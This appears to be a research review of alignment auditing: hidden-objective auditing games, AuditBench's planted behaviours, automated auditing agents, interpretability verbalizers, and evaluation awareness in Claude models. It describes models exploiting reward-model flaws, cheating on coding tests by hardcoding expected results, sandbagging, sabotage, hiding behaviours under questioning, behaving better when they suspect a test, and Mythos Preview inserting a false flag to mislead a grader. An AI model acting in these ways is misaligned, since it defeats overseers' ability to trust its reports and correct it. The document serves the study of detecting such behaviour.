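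An auditor could describe the finished model by listing 47 habits, or by saying that it does what it has learned reward models score highly. The second description also predicts that the model will exploit flaws left out of the second stage. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using a replica built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The replica began to exploit five held-out flaws when they trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, but it generalised worse when they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers. Models trained on similar examples can therefore need different descriptions, and an auditor has to test held-out flaws to tell such models apart.

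*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later collection of models for testing auditors, reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. The evidence available in that game included the training data and a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the fictional documents.

Marks and others also had the model write as someone other than the assistant. It revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it completed a text about an assistant with strange habits. An auditor who draws 20 samples therefore has a 21% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer with the first method and a 91% chance with the second. But after Sheshadri and colleagues trained their replica to resist questioning, both rates fell to nearly zero.

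### Automated auditors

People who have learned the answer can't play the auditing game again, so researchers at Anthropic had language models play it instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent, a model that plans its own investigation and can chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect dictionary features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of individual runs. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

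Pooling helps partly because it gives the agent more chances. If runs are independent, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time. But pooling still requires a way to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it may do worse on other models.

Another of their agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

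Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were the key to winning the game. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on text that included the fictional documents and failed with one trained on other text. They worry that the first dictionary was working as a complicated search engine for the documents. An auditor would need the documents to train that dictionary, and could search them directly instead.

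### Finding the concept that unites the habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with two tools trained only on general text. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other was a natural language autoencoder, whose verbalizer writes an English description of an activation. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it was unfamiliar with the original game, and gave it different combinations of the two tools, conversation with the target, and searches of the training data. The auditor won if its report established that the target represented its habits as documented flaws of reward models.

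Agents with the verbalizer could win without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, applied the verbalizer to the answer and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". Dictionary features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the concept that connected them. The verbalizer helped agents recognize the concept behind habits they had already found, but it did not help them find significantly more habits.

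This is an advantage over a list of features, but the experiment's design limits it. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about the Oxford study. This is realistic, since an auditor of a real model would also start from a copy, but it means the verbalizer might recognise chocolate in a recipe and supply the Oxford study from its own weights, even if the activation contained nothing about reward models. A useful null test would be to give the verbalizer activations from the model before it was trained on the fictional documents and see whether it still mentions reward models.

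The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Without that work, an auditor would not have known which layer to choose. Verbalizers trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific habits but never reward models. Anthropic used a verbalizer at that same relative depth on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The best depth may differ between models, but failing to find a unifying concept at that depth would be weak evidence that none exists.

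Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two researchers first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the model's instructions until its grades matched theirs, so the match on those reports doesn't show how accurate it was on others. They also told it to give credit for evidence from inside the model being audited, because an earlier grader had given reports with such evidence too little credit. The change seems fair, but it makes the results hard to compare with the earlier 13% and 42%.

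Ordinary search was enough for agents that had only the data from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional documents almost immediately. The verbalizer didn't help them and was nearly a distraction. Agents that also had data from the later stages did worse, because they assumed the problem came from those stages and mostly searched that data. The verbalizer helped these agents.

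The replica provides some evidence that a dictionary can find a unifying concept. Using a public dictionary that had never been trained on the fictional documents, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active on those documents and also when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimals or recommended a film. However, they found it among the 20 most active features on prompts from the data that had taught the model its habits, and a blind auditor would not have that data. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor could not have guessed its role from its usual label. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team win.

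*Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, makes a stronger claim for features that cover many behaviours. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. The paper attributes this to features for a "persona", roughly a character that the model plays. If such features control the behaviour, an auditor could describe a wide range of bad answers with one concept. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the study as a case in which dictionaries exposed features linked to problematic behaviour. However, the study started from a known problem, so it doesn't show how often auditors would succeed without knowing what to look for.

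### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single game can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some models flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code. The researchers taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents that describe it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. This gives four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

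Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if a grading model judged any of them correct. With ten guesses, a run could succeed by luck, since "it flatters users" is a sensible guess about many models. Running the same agent on Llama with nothing planted in it could measure how often lucky guesses occur.

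| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings that the target's answers must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by a separate testing agent | 30.9% |
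| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Much of their advantage came from the second model, because the same techniques did no better than chat without it. Steering towards honesty did harm because the target often reported faults it didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

The average success rate across the five tools that read or change activations rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Dictionaries helped little on any type of model.

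There were exceptions for individual behaviours. One model criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with dictionary features, several of which concerned AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and in 15 with two of the prompt-writing tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the activation tools helped the auditor discover this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and discovered the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

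Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools can produce relevant evidence without helping the auditor reach the right conclusion, one of their main results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. The dictionary features for the model that cheats on programming problems included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming. Anyone who knew the answer would see the connection, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Researchers will therefore overestimate a tool if they judge it by whether its output looks relevant once they know the answer. This is also a reason for caution about the single feature in the replica.

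The way a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points there. The model in the original game also learned about its flaws from documents, so it may resemble the easier cases. A real model's training data may not include a document that names the root cause.

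A model may also lack the concept the auditor is looking for. In the paper *Auditing games for sandbagging*, researchers trained models to underperform deliberately, and they warn that real models might do this without representing that they are doing it. An auditor who searched the activations for "deliberately failing" would then find nothing, even though the model was still performing below its ability.

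### Before a release

Developers also audit models before release, when nobody yet knows what the audit should find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's procedure on five models for which they knew the correct answer. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Coin flips would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their intentions, so the result doesn't extend to models that do hide them.

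Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model, describes what the company found when it audited the model using dictionaries and plain-language descriptions. Anthropic calls the tool that writes the descriptions an "activation oracle", although it was not trained to answer particular questions. Researchers also chose dictionary features for concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness, and monitored them on some of the training transcripts. Another Claude model then filtered the flagged transcripts.

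Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages. In one example, a distressed user wrote in the middle of the night and mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian several words before "vodka", at the word "next" in "the next room", and a dictionary feature for Russia became active at the same word. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

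This pattern led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. Such examples would have taught the model to guess a user's native language from slight hints. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

The dictionary and the verbalizer read the same activations, so their agreement shows mainly that the model represented Russian early. The faulty examples are better evidence about the cause, because the researchers predicted them before finding them. Retraining the model without those examples would test this most directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the verbalizer to study why Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, after its own calculations produced 24. They say this helped them trace the behaviour to training data as well.

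### The tool result that the model ignored

In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and a tool for running code. The right answer was 491, but they rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Dictionary features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model was misrepresenting the result on purpose.

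They then made an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output through later features. The graph showed two competing routes. One led from the tool's result to 492. The other, stronger route led from the original question, where the model had already worked out that the answer ended in 91. The deception features became active only after the model wrote 491. The verbalizer's text at that point also described a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, the imagined user asked whether the model was sure.

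Anthropic concludes that the model copied its earlier calculation and only then represented its report as misleading. The order of events supports this. The case shows that an auditor could misinterpret a list of active features without checking when each became active or what it contributed. Attribution graphs are estimates, so the auditor could test the explanation directly by changing the stored answer to 493 and checking whether the model then reports 493.

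### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They usually detect it when the model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answer, which Opus 4.6 seldom did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested that the model did not express. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, ran the verbalizer on each token, and had a grading model check whether the resulting text referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of these texts did. Two researchers graded 186 of the verbalizer's texts by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

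By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The comparison set was 50 transcripts of people working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Two of the 50 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers treat the resulting 4% as roughly the level of background noise. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

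Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers made three changes that should alter how strongly it suspects a test:

- **Type of transcript.** They compared evaluations with ordinary use, and measured awareness was generally higher on evaluations.
- **Steering.** They subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing. Adding this difference during six evaluations raised measured awareness on all six, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
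- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 evaluations to sound more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The results make it unlikely that the measurements are random, but they are weaker evidence that the verbalizer is detecting a suspicion in the model rather than test-like features of the text. Multiple-choice questions look like an exam, and a verbalizer could describe them as one even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its situation. Rewriting the question removes both the exam format and any suspicion it caused, so it can't separate the two. Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but it adds a direction for "undergoing testing"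 to the activations that the verbalizer reads. A good verbalizer should therefore mention testing whether or not the rest of the model uses that direction.

The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if just one of 50 tokens produces a reference to testing. If each token independently had a 0.45% chance of producing one, about 20% of transcripts would count as aware. With 200 tokens per transcript, the share would rise to 59% without any change in the model. A figure of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, or that it is certain of being tested in a fifth of cases. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

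One evaluation tests whether the model will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model's responses mentioned being tested more often than the verbalizer indicated, so the measure clearly missed something. A sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant part of a response thousands of tokens long, but the verbalizer's output did not refer to testing even for tokens next to an explicit mention.

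The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gathered separate evidence using only questions, and Anthropic published the results. An early version of Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. When the institute showed the models two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, and the earlier models did so 62% and 72% of the time. Opus 4.6 can therefore tell evaluations from other conversations when asked, but it might not do so unprompted.

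Apollo Research also tested early versions of Opus 4.6, which often did say that they were being evaluated. How often a model mentions a test evidently depends a good deal on the test. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but it declined to give a formal assessment because it did not think it could learn much about the model without substantial further experiments. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, an outside commentary, predicts that later Opus models will recognise tests more often and mention them less.

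### Whether the awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic suppressed a model's awareness of being tested to see whether that awareness affects its behavior. The researchers made four directions from pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated or implied that the model was in a test or a fictional scenario, and the other stated the opposite. They subtracted one direction at a time while an automated auditor tested the model. As controls, they used directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

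One of the four directions was the difference between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation". Subtracting it made the model misbehave moderately more and mention being tested less often. The increase in misbehaviour came mostly from the model being more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. With this direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

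An auditor who had tried only one of those three would have concluded that awareness hardly mattered. All four were plausible ways to turn the concept into a direction, so the result depends on which one the auditor chooses. Anthropic points out two explanations for the large effect. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, in which case evaluations make it look safer than it is. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users. Subtracting the direction removes the suspicion in either case, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing how the model responds to real misuse attempts with and without the direction subtracted would be more informative.

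### A misleading flag in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, includes an example of what the model represented about its grader. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Nothing it wrote explained why. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer's text described a presumed grader and presented the line as a trick to mislead that grader.

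Anyone with the transcript can check that the model broke the rule and added a false statement, but the model's purpose is harder to establish. The verbalizer might have inferred deception from the false label next to a macro, much as a human reader would. The earlier experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description used Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting, so it supports the method more than the account of what Mythos Preview was doing.

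### What people outside the company can check

Anyone can download the replica of the auditing game and the *AuditBench* models and test other tools on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released their training code and autoencoders for several open models. Claude's activations and training data are not public, so outsiders can't repeat most of the pre-release audits.

| Finding | Other evidence for it | What outsiders must take on trust |
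|---|---|---|
| Switches into Russian came from faulty training data | A dictionary feature, a changed prompt and the examples themselves | That the examples exist and caused the switches |
| The ignored tool result was not planned deception | An attribution graph and imagined replies from the user | The activations behind both |
| Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so | Three indirect checks, and the UK institute's results on recognition when asked | That the recognition occurs unprompted |
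| Mythos Preview added a line to mislead a grader | The script shows the macro and the false line | The purpose of the line |

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the methods share a source. In the work on natural language autoencoders, Claude models wrote the text that taught the verbalizer its style, judged whether its claims were true, conducted the audits and graded the audit reports. The target was also a Claude model. People checked samples at some of these stages, including the 186 texts and the 22 reports.

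*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of the card for a later model, makes the same complaint. It warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions, and argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests. The reviewer argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic could easily fix part of this by having another company's model grade the same transcripts and publishing how often the two graders disagree.
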